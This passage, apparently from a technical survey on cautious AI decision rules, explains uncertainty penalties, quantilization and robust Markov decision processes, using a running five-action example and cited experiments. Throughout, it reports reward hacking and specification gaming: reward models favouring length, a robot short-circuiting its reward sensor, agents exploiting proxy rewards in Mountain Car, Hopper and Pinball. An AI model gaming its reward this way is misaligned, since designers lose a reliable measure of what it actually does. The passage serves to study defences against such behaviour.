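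In the five-action example, the variances are 9 for D and 576 for E, so the variance penalty is much harsher on E relative to D. The agent now picks E only if λ is below 1/189, and picks D if λ is between 1/189 and 2/9. Above λ = 1/8, the penalty is too harsh, because it gives E a score below −60, its value under Trap. As Hahami and colleagues point out, no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below the lowest of them. They derive the variance penalty by assuming that the uncertainty is normally distributed, but E has only two possible values, which is far from a normal distribution.

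Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the typical error in a variance estimated from five members is about 71% of the true variance. If a designer draws five models at random from the posterior, the probability that Fine holds in all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. All five then assign E a value of 20, so the penalty is zero and the agent takes E. With 50 models, this probability falls to 0.5%. A larger ensemble does not help if all its members share the same mistake, which Hahami and colleagues note can happen with reward models.

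Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement among human annotators, and gives a reward less weight when either is high. In experiments on grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the proxy's error is at most an increasing function of the two disagreements. People may keep disagreeing however many of them the designers ask, so the resulting caution need not fade as evidence accumulates.

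### Prediction error as a penalty for language models

Another method takes less compute because it needs only one reward model, and it measures how unusual a response is for that model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this method to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. The paper adapts a technique for making agents explore. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar inputs, and its prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones. Exploration methods add this error to the reward as a bonus, but Yu and colleagues subtract it as a penalty.

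Their fixed network is the first ten layers of the reward model. They trained the second network to reproduce those layers' output on the language model's own responses to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This required no correct answers or human ratings. In use, each response gets the reward model's score minus λ times the second network's squared prediction error, after both are put on a common scale.

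The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues tested the method on new GSM8K questions, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, without retraining the predictor for the last two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 responses.

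| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Lowest penalty | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty improved on the reward model alone in all three tests. On GSM8K, accuracy without the penalty peaked at 79.3% and then fell by 7.7 points as N grew. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell by 1.5 points. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone was harmful at large N, where accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

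On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned to give higher scores for superficial features such as length, which made its scores misleading on unfamiliar and harder problems. Subtracting a penalty of fixed weight corrected only part of this error. An agent would have needed a larger λ on these problems but could not have known this without checking some answers.

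Part of the gain may come from penalizing unusual formatting rather than uncertainty. The questions required the final answer in a fixed format, and the reward model often preferred long explanations that ignored it. In one example, the reward model ranked an incorrect, badly formatted response first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted response from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems many responses contain the right answer but not in the required format. A penalty that detected only unusual formatting would therefore still raise measured accuracy.

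Two further experiments show that the results depend on how designers measure unfamiliarity. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's layers with a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method at the same penalty weight. Predictors that reproduced the reward model's layers more accurately gave slightly worse results, because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. Prediction error is therefore a rough sign of unfamiliarity, and it may be smaller than the reward model's error, in which case Jin and colleagues' guarantee does not apply.

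Yu and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for a simplified setting in which responses are normally distributed points in a space with many dimensions. The reward model is right about a few dimensions and may be wrong about the others. With a suitable penalty, the expected loss compared with the best of the N responses stays below a limit that does not depend on N, whereas the loss from choosing the response with the highest predicted reward keeps growing with N. But they assume that the true reward depends only on the dimensions the reward model is right about, so an unfamiliar feature never makes a response better and the agent loses nothing by avoiding it.

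### Penalizing actions or penalizing distance

Designers can also penalize a policy for moving away from the base distribution, rather than penalizing uncertain actions one by one. Huang and colleagues do this for best-of-N sampling with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Yu and colleagues object that such a penalty treats all equally rare responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so it may reject a rare response that really is better. A penalty on individual responses can avoid this when the prediction error is low.

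Buckman and colleagues make a similar case in offline reinforcement learning, showing that penalizing distance amounts to assuming the largest possible uncertainty about every departure from the recorded behaviour, however much data the agent has. In their experiments on a small grid world, agents with an uncertainty penalty approached the best policy as the data grew, while those with a distance penalty did not. For example, a record of 200,000 decisions would include about 10,000 trials of action D, enough to know its value well, but always taking D would still have a density ratio of 20. A fixed distance penalty would therefore still count against D when there is no longer any reason for caution.

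The argument assumes that the agent can tell which of its estimates are wrong. Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires only that the proxy be accurate on average under the base distribution, which designers can check by testing a sample of ordinary responses. To check a penalty on rare responses, they would have to find and evaluate rare responses. Best-of-N sampling is also an easy test for the penalty, because every candidate comes from the base distribution, where an action like E never appears. If E were a candidate, a penalty on individual actions could still be too small to outweigh a high estimate, while a penalty on divergence from the base distribution would be infinite.

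## Quantilization: sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Quantilization limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the base distribution, no matter how high the action's estimated value is. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, which announced it in *New paper* in November 2015.

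A q-quantilizer, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by proxy reward. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to those probabilities. Each kept action has the new probability

base probability / q,

except the last one, which may fit only in part and gets whatever probability remains.

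With q = 0.2, E ranks first but contributes nothing because its base probability is zero. D contributes 0.05 and C contributes 0.15, which add up to q. The agent therefore chooses D with probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and C with probability 0.75, and its mean proxy reward is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.5. With q = 0.3, only a third of B's base probability would be included, and the agent would choose B with probability 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilization so that actions tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

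| q | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | Worth under Fine | Worth under Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.8 | 5.85 | 5.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and with a very small q it always takes the best action in the support, which is D. It never takes E, even if a software change raises E's estimate to 1,000. The same change to D's estimate would leave D's probability at 0.25. But the agent also avoids E when the fault makes every familiar action worth −30. Good results with D would not make the agent take D more often unless the designers updated the base distribution.

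MIRI describes quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, including building a maximizer to do the task. If people rarely do that, a quantilizer that samples from human behaviour will rarely do it either.

### The limit on hidden costs

Taylor supposed that the proxy may overstate the true reward of any action. The designers don't know which actions it overstates, only that the overstatement averages at most k under the base distribution.

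A quantilizer raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Its average hidden cost is the sum, over all actions, of the new probability times the cost. Since no cost is negative, replacing each new probability with the base probability divided by q cannot lower this sum, and the result is at most k/q. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the average hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

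*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The picker can trust the heap without trusting any particular apple, but someone who searches for the most unusual apple may well find the rotten one. If the base distribution takes some disastrous action once in a million choices, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000.

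Under Trap, the only familiar action with a hidden cost is D, whose estimate of 9 is too high by 9. D makes up 5% of past behaviour, so k = 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. With q = 0.2, the bound allows an average cost of at most 0.45/0.2 = 2.25, which guarantees an average true reward of at least 7.5 − 2.25 = 5.25. The agent gets 5.25 under Trap, so k alone cannot give a better bound. E's error of 72 does not matter, because E has zero probability under both the base distribution and the quantilizer.

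The guarantee is slightly worse than the 5.35 that the base distribution earns. As q shrinks, the mean proxy reward rises, but so does the allowance for hidden costs. For k = 0.45, the guarantee is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 5.7. Designers therefore need an estimate of k to choose q well, and any error in that estimate is multiplied by 1/q in the guarantee.

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest mean proxy reward of any rule that keeps the average hidden cost at or below 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. Such a rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, because it would exceed the cost bound if that action carried all the cost. Within this limit on probabilities, a rule gets the most proxy reward by raising the highest-ranked actions to 1/q times their base probability, one after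 another, until the probabilities add up to one.

The theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about where the costs are. In the five-action example, however, they know that C is worth 7 under both hypotheses. The agent with a large uncertainty penalty uses this knowledge and always takes C, which earns 7 under Trap, while the 0.2-quantilizer earns 5.25. But if both hypotheses were wrong and C carried the whole hidden cost, C's true value would be 7 − 0.45/0.15 = 4, and the quantilizer's guarantee would still be 5.25.

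A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, suggested skipping the top of the ranking and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. In the example, leaving out the top 5% removes D, and sampling from the next 20% gives C three quarters of the time and B one quarter. This earns 6.75 under both hypotheses, more than the quantilizer earns under Trap. But the guarantee against a cost in an unknown place falls from 5.25 to 4.5, because the mean proxy reward is lower and the density ratios stay the same. Skipping the top makes sense only if the designers have reason to think the costs are concentrated there.

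### When the proxy can also be too low

Taylor's hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. In its *robust reward problem*, an action's true reward is its proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The agent knows that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the base distribution. This bound reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in the demonstrations. The best rule, meaning the one with the highest guaranteed true reward, depends on how large or small a single action's hidden reward can be.

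If the hidden reward is never more than c, the quantilizer's guarantee is

mean proxy reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

With c = 0, this is Taylor's bound. Even a small c can lower the guarantee a lot, because hidden gains on some actions leave room for larger hidden losses on others. If A, B and C each have a hidden reward of 1, D can have a hidden reward of −28 and the average under the base distribution is still −0.45. The 0.2-quantilizer's guaranteed reward then drops from 5.25 to 1.25, while imitation still guarantees 5.35. Carey shows that some quantilizer always has the best guarantee in this case, but it may be the one with q = 1, which is the same as imitation. In the five-action example, sampling from less than the whole distribution improves the guarantee only if k + c is below 0.8.

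Any rule that gives positive probability to an action outside the support has no guarantee, because the demonstrations place no limit on that action's hidden loss. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation with maximization. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has a base probability of zero. A method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations therefore has no lower limit on its true reward.

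The result changes if hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not. Suppose no action is more than 3 worse than its estimate. The maximizer takes E and is guaranteed at least 12 − 3 = 9. The imitator is still guaranteed 5.35. The 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed only 4.5, because a hidden bonus on A, which the quantilizer never takes, can offset a loss of 3 on both C and D. If losses could reach 72, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to −60, and imitation would have the best guarantee. Carey proved that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating, so a compromise between them cannot improve the guarantee.

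If gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee, because any other strategy takes at least one action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. For example, a loss of 2,000 on D and a gain of 200 on A cancel out under the base distribution, but the 0.2-quantilizer never takes A and loses 500 on average.

Designers can rely on the first case in a game where the score measures everything except one forbidden trick, because avoiding the trick never earns more than the score. The case fits poorly if ordinary actions have large unmeasured effects, both good and bad. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The good and bad effects may roughly cancel out in human behaviour, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the benefit.

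### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent received a proxy in place of the usual reward.

In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible. The proxy was how far to the right the car was, and the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill without going on to the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball this way.

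The demonstrations were 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, whereas the imitator learned from all the runs.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, and those with larger q did about as well. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

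Quantilization did best in Hopper, even though it has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks whose hidden reward has an upper limit. The guarantee concerns the worst possible hidden reward, and Hopper's was far from the worst. There, the human runs that leaned further forward also tended to do better on the true reward, so by imitating the top runs, the quantilizer imitated good ones.

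Training errors probably explain part of the result in Video Pinball. The theory assumes an agent that samples exactly from the top fraction, but a network trained on a few hundred runs only approximates this. In Mountain Car and Hopper, a smaller q led to a higher proxy reward, as expected. Video Pinball showed no clear trend, which suggests that the networks had not learned what distinguished the best games. The top 1% of 380 games is only about four. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an accurate quantilizer would do in the one case that the theory covers.

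### Sampling when some rewards are corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some situations. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the errors can take any form, no agent can do well, since the robot cannot rule out that the shower is good and its reward for baking cakes is the faulty one. They proved that every agent's worst-case loss is then at least half that of the worst agent.

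An agent's prospects are better if few situations are corrupt and many have high true rewards. Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent first visits every situation, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. This is quantilization with a base distribution that gives every situation equal probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof assumes that high rewards are common enough that, for any value t, at most a fraction t of the situations have a true reward below t.

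Suppose one of 1,000 situations is corrupt. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the corrupt share, or 0.968. At least 32 situations reach it, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent therefore has about a 97% chance of picking a sound situation worth at least 0.968, and its expected loss compared with a perfect agent is at most 0.06 per step. Under the same conditions, an agent that goes to the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the available reward.

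The random choice helps because corrupt situations tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers, but how much it helps depends on what the agent chooses among. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good situation and many others lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that picks randomly among actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt situation, while one that picks randomly between the two situations has an even chance of reaching the good one. Sampling from the policies with the highest observed reward can fail in the same way, because many of them may get their reward from the same faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a more general agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from different situations, but they consider it impractical because it needs far too much data and computation.

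They also ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax is a variant of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
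|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so an even draw among those tiles would earn 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results with two and four goal tiles roughly match this. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds did much worse than an even draw, which the rule itself cannot explain. The grid breaks the assumption behind the bound, since most of its tiles are worth only 0.1. The simulations show that random choice can help even when the proof's conditions don't hold, but individual runs varied a lot because an agent that drew the corrupt tile stayed on it.

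### Quantilizing a sequence of choices

An agent that quantilizes each decision separately can move much further from past behaviour than it could in a single decision at the same q. Suppose it makes five choices at q = 0.2, and that people choose independently each time. The probability of taking D all five times is 0.05⁵ under the base distribution, or about one in 3.2 million, and 0.25⁵ under the quantilizer, or about one in 1,000. The density ratio of the whole sequence is 5⁵ = 3,125, and with ten choices it could be almost ten million.

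This is not a problem if the hidden harms of the steps simply add up, because each step's average harm is at most five times what it is under the base distribution, and so is the total. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of choices. If D were a drug that is harmless once but fatal five times in a row, the limit on the risk of death would be 3,125 times the risk under the base distribution. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of an agent that quantilizes each day's stock trading, where links between the days can produce a worse outcome than one would expect from any single day.

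The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole sequences. It ranks all possible sequences of five choices by their total proxy reward and samples from the top fifth, so no sequence becomes more than five times as likely as under the base distribution. This improves performance less than quantilizing each step does. Five draws from the base distribution have a mean total of 29, which rises to 37.5 with quantilizing at each step but only to about 32.5 with quantilizing whole sequences. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.72 also keeps the overall ratio at about 5, and gives a mean total of about 30.5.

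Ranking whole series soon becomes impractical, and in most problems the agent also has to respond to what happens along the way. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with a version of the rule for complete policies. The quantilal policy is the one that maximizes

average proxy reward − η × (largest visit ratio),

where η (eta) is the average hidden cost under the reference policy. The visit ratio of a situation is the share of time that the new policy spends in it, divided by the share that the reference policy spends in it. With only one decision, and with the ratios taken over actions, the formula gives an ordinary quantilizer and also determines q. For η = 0.45 in the five-action example, it selects q = 0.5.

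Kosoy proved that a computer can find the exact quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided the problem has finitely many situations, known transition probabilities and rewards discounted at a constant rate. Since the ratios concern situations, the rule also covers familiar actions with unfamiliar results. For example, if nobody in the record ever swallowed fifty tablets, any policy that leads to someone doing so has an infinite ratio.

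The rule assumes that each hidden cost belongs to a single situation, so it detects a dangerous combination of choices only if the description of a situation includes the earlier choices. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million possible histories, so even an algorithm that is efficient relative to the number of situations may be too slow.

### Best-of-N sampling as an approximation

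Best-of-N sampling takes the highest-scoring of N draws from the base distribution. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* calls it simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. Let u be the share of the base distribution that an option outranks. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives that the chosen option's rank has the density N × u^(N−1), which peaks at N for the top rank. Best-of-N therefore never makes an option more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

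Relative to the trusted distribution, best-of-5's probabilities rise gradually towards the top, whereas a quantilizer's jump from zero to the limit at the cut-off. Best-of-5 takes D with probability 0.23, C with 0.45, B with 0.30 and A with 0.03. It earns 5.06 under Trap, compared with 5.25 for the 0.2-quantilizer. Its mean proxy reward is also lower, at 7.1 compared with 7.5, which is consistent with Taylor's theorem that no rule with the same limit can have a higher mean proxy reward than the quantilizer.

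The true reward of best-of-N under Trap rises from 5.35 for a single draw to 5.43 for two, then falls to 5.06 for five and 4.08 for ten. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows how designers can look for this turning point. The proxy affects the result of best-of-N only through the average true reward at each proxy rank. Designers who score one pool of responses with the proxy and check their true rewards can therefore estimate the true reward for every N up to the size of the pool, and they could use the same pool to choose q.

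The losses grow faster when the proxy is less accurate. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least ε√N/6, where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base distribution. Their bound based on the coverage coefficient limits a quantilizer's average error to ε/√q, which equals ε√N when q = 1/N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures performance by how often a response beats a rival response, and proves an upper bound on the loss. One part of the bound grows roughly in proportion to N times the proxy's error and another shrinks as the search covers more good responses, so choosing N involves the same compromise as choosing q.

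Designers can apply quantilization to a language model they trust by drawing many responses, scoring them, and picking one at random from the top fraction. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, therefore seems too cautious about language models when it calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Getting a model that deserves the trust is harder.

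### Is a quantilizer only a maximizer with less output?

Critics can object that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with restricted output. Suppose someone draws a long list of random options from the base distribution and asks a maximizer for the number of the best one. If the maximizer can answer with only n bits, it can choose among the first 2ⁿ options, which is best-of-N with N = 2ⁿ. A q-quantilizer is therefore roughly a maximizer that can send log₂(1/q) bits, which is 2.3 bits for q = 0.2, 6.6 for q = 0.01 and about 20 for q = one in a million. Researchers had already considered restricting the output of a powerful AI and found it unsatisfactory, so the critics conclude that quantilization adds little.

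The equivalence is roughly right, but how dangerous a given number of bits is depends on the list of options. Suppose the options are random signals to a robot's motors. Almost all of them make it twitch on the floor, so getting a cup of coffee requires an extremely small q, and therefore many bits. A harmful plan that takes 30 bits to describe makes up about a billionth of all random plans. If q also has to be around a billionth before the robot does anything useful, the quantilizer may well pick the harmful plan.

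Now suppose people have steered the robot by remote control and made coffee in half of their attempts. If the proxy can recognize coffee, a 0.25-quantilizer that samples from their behaviour would succeed nearly every time. It adds only two bits of selection, and the rest of its behaviour comes from the operators. It is at most four times as likely as they are to take a harmful plan.

Another reader of *explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligent system could fill the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action. This could happen if the base distribution gave every possible action the same probability, but not if it were based on human behaviour, because all the variations together would then be no more likely than people are to do anything of the kind.

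## Maximizing the worst case over possible worlds

Maxmin choice requires a list of possible worlds instead of the trusted distribution of behaviour that a quantilizer requires. The agent scores each option by its value in the world on the list that is worst for that option, then takes the option with the highest score. In the five-action example, the lowest values are 5 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C, 0 for D and −60 for E, so the agent takes C. It ignores the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so it would take C even if Trap had a probability of one in a million, as long as Trap stayed on the list.

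The agent assumes the worst only about which world it is in. Within each world, it still averages over chance outcomes. In some early work on reinforcement learning, the agent assumed the worst about chance outcomes as well, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in unknown proportions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg used an urn of this kind to argue that people treat ignorance differently from known risk. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single probability for blue justifies both choices, because the first makes sense only if blue is less likely than red, and the second only if it is more likely.

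Both choices make sense for somebody who considers every possible mixture of blue and green and goes by the lowest chance of winning.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or green | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule, maxmin expected utility, its foundations by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either bet. A bet on blue or a bet on green could be certain to lose, but a coin toss between the two wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains. Another condition is that mixing two bets with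 the same sure payment, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.

The theorem does not specify which distributions belong in the set, so how cautious maxmin is depends on the set the designers choose. In the five-action example, if the set includes every probability of Trap between 0.05 and 0.2, the lowest mean values are 7 for C, 8 for D and 4 for E, so the agent takes D. With an upper limit below 1/7 the agent would take E, and with an upper limit above 0.3 it would take C.

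### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequence of decisions. It consists of a list of situations, the actions available in each, and, for every action in every situation, a reward and the probability of each possible next situation. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these transition probabilities lie in some set, called the uncertainty set. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward over that set.

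Designers can build the set of possible worlds from recorded trials. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, includes every distribution whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a limit inversely proportional to the number of trials. Suppose an action can only succeed or fail, and it succeeded in 50 of 100 trials. At a 95% confidence level, the set contains success probabilities from about 0.40 to 0.60. After 5,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the range narrows to about 0.49 to 0.51, so the agent becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates.

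If the true probabilities all lie in the set, the agent earns on average at least the worst-case value it computed. But if the set for each action has a 95% confidence level, the probability that 100 independently estimated sets all contain the truth is below 1%, so 95% confidence in the whole policy requires wider sets.

The direction in which designers measure the divergence determines whether the set allows for results that have never occurred. Iyengar's set excludes them, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives them a positive probability. After 100 trials of an action without an accident, the agent considers no world in which that action can cause one. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also describe sets that swap the two distributions in the formula. With the same limit on the divergence, such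 a set allows an accident probability of up to 1.9%. If an accident reduces the reward by 1,000, this lowers the action's worst-case value by 19.

If an action has never been tried, the confidence region rules out none of the situations the action could lead to, so the agent assumes the worst one on the list. Ni and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the two-armed gambling machine, describe most cautious methods of offline reinforcement learning similarly, as preparing for the worst, or nearly the worst, among all models that fit the recorded data.

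### An adversary that chooses separately in each situation

Researchers often picture the worst case as the work of an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the transition probabilities that hurt the agent most. They usually assume that the adversary's choice in one situation doesn't restrict its choices in others, an assumption called rectangularity.

The assumption lets the agent use dynamic programming, the same kind of backward calculation as in pessimistic value iteration:

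value of a situation = highest, over actions, of the lowest, over transition probabilities, of (expected reward + expected value of the next situation).

Each minimum involves only the transition probabilities for one situation. Because the adversary chooses these probabilities separately for each situation, it can reach all the minima at once, and its choices together make up one worst-case world in the set. If the choices were linked, the worst probabilities for one situation might rule out the worst for another, and the computed value could be lower than the value in any world the agent considers possible.

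*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that, without the rectangularity assumption, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. No known method solves all large problems of that kind in a reasonable time. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that rectangular sets are in general the only ones that dynamic programming can handle. When the assumption holds, robustness adds little computing time. In Iyengar's tests with 500 situations and ten actions, the robust calculation took about 9 seconds and the ordinary one about 5.

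Letting the adversary choose separately at each step can make the agent too cautious. Iyengar illustrates this with a version of Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, first tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The number of blue balls is the same at both steps, but the adversary can assume a different number at each. Against a bet on red, it can first assume that there are no blue balls, which gives a 1/3 chance that the ball is not green. It can then assume that there are 60 blue balls, which gives a 1/3 chance that a ball that isn't green is red. The worst-case chance of red is therefore 1/9, although a third of the balls are red.

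The same trick can reverse the agent's choice. Against a bet on "blue or green", the adversary first assumes that there are no green balls and then that there are no blue ones, so the worst-case chance of winning is 0. The agent therefore prefers the bet on red, whose worst-case chance is 1/9, even though "blue or green" is certain to win twice as often. It would have chosen correctly if it had learned the colour in one step.

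An adversary that can choose again at every visit also makes learning useless. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the rewarding action stays the same, the agent can choose at random once, see the result, and then repeat the good action, for an expected total of 99.5 over 100 rounds. If the adversary can swap the actions between rounds, the most the agent can guarantee is an expected total of 50, by choosing at random every round.

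Nilim and El Ghaoui build their uncertainty sets on the assumption that the transition probabilities are fixed, but they let the adversary vary them over time because the fixed version seems too hard to solve. They knew that this made the problem more pessimistic. Iyengar shows that the two versions give the same worst case for any policy that ignores the past. The difference matters for policies that learn, and an agent in unfamiliar surroundings needs such a policy.

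### Must the agent already know every situation?

Cohen and Hutter object that research on robust Markov decision processes assumes the agent already approximately knows all the transition probabilities. To learn them, the agent would have to visit every situation, including the failures that its caution should prevent.

Iyengar's experiments fit this description. They used randomly generated problems in which the agent decides when to stop a process. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. This is a good trade-off, but the data contained a million transitions among only 100 situations, from a process that eventually reaches all of them, so the agent had no unfamiliar situations to avoid.

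The theory can still represent an untried action by letting any situation on the list follow it. The objection is strongest in complex environments, where hardly any situation occurs twice, so nearly every action is untried in its exact situation. If the set of possible worlds treats each situation separately, the agent has no way to generalize from one to another. The calculation also leaves out any failure that the designers didn't put on the list.

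### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's own agent has no list of situations. It considers a collection of world models, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the complete history so far. The collection may be infinite, and the designers give every model in it a positive prior probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

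1. It updates the probabilities of its world models, and of its models of the mentor's behaviour, by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps them, starting from the top, until their total probability exceeds β (beta), a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over the kept models. This value is the pessimistic value.
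4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

In the five-action example, an agent with β = 0.85 keeps only the world Fine, because Fine's probability of 0.9 exceeds β. The agent values E at 20 and takes it. With β = 0.95, Fine's probability is too low, so the agent also keeps Trap and takes C. The agent's choice changes abruptly at β = 0.9.

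An agent with a low β can be more reckless than one that maximizes the mean estimate. If E were worth −6,000 under Trap, the mean estimate of its value would be −582, and an agent maximizing the mean would refuse it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would still take E, because it leaves Trap out of the calculation however low E's value is there.

The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the possibilities. Suppose they replace Fine with ten slightly different versions, each with a probability of 0.09. Trap, at 0.1, is now the most probable single model, so the agent keeps it at any β and takes C, although its opinion of E has not changed.

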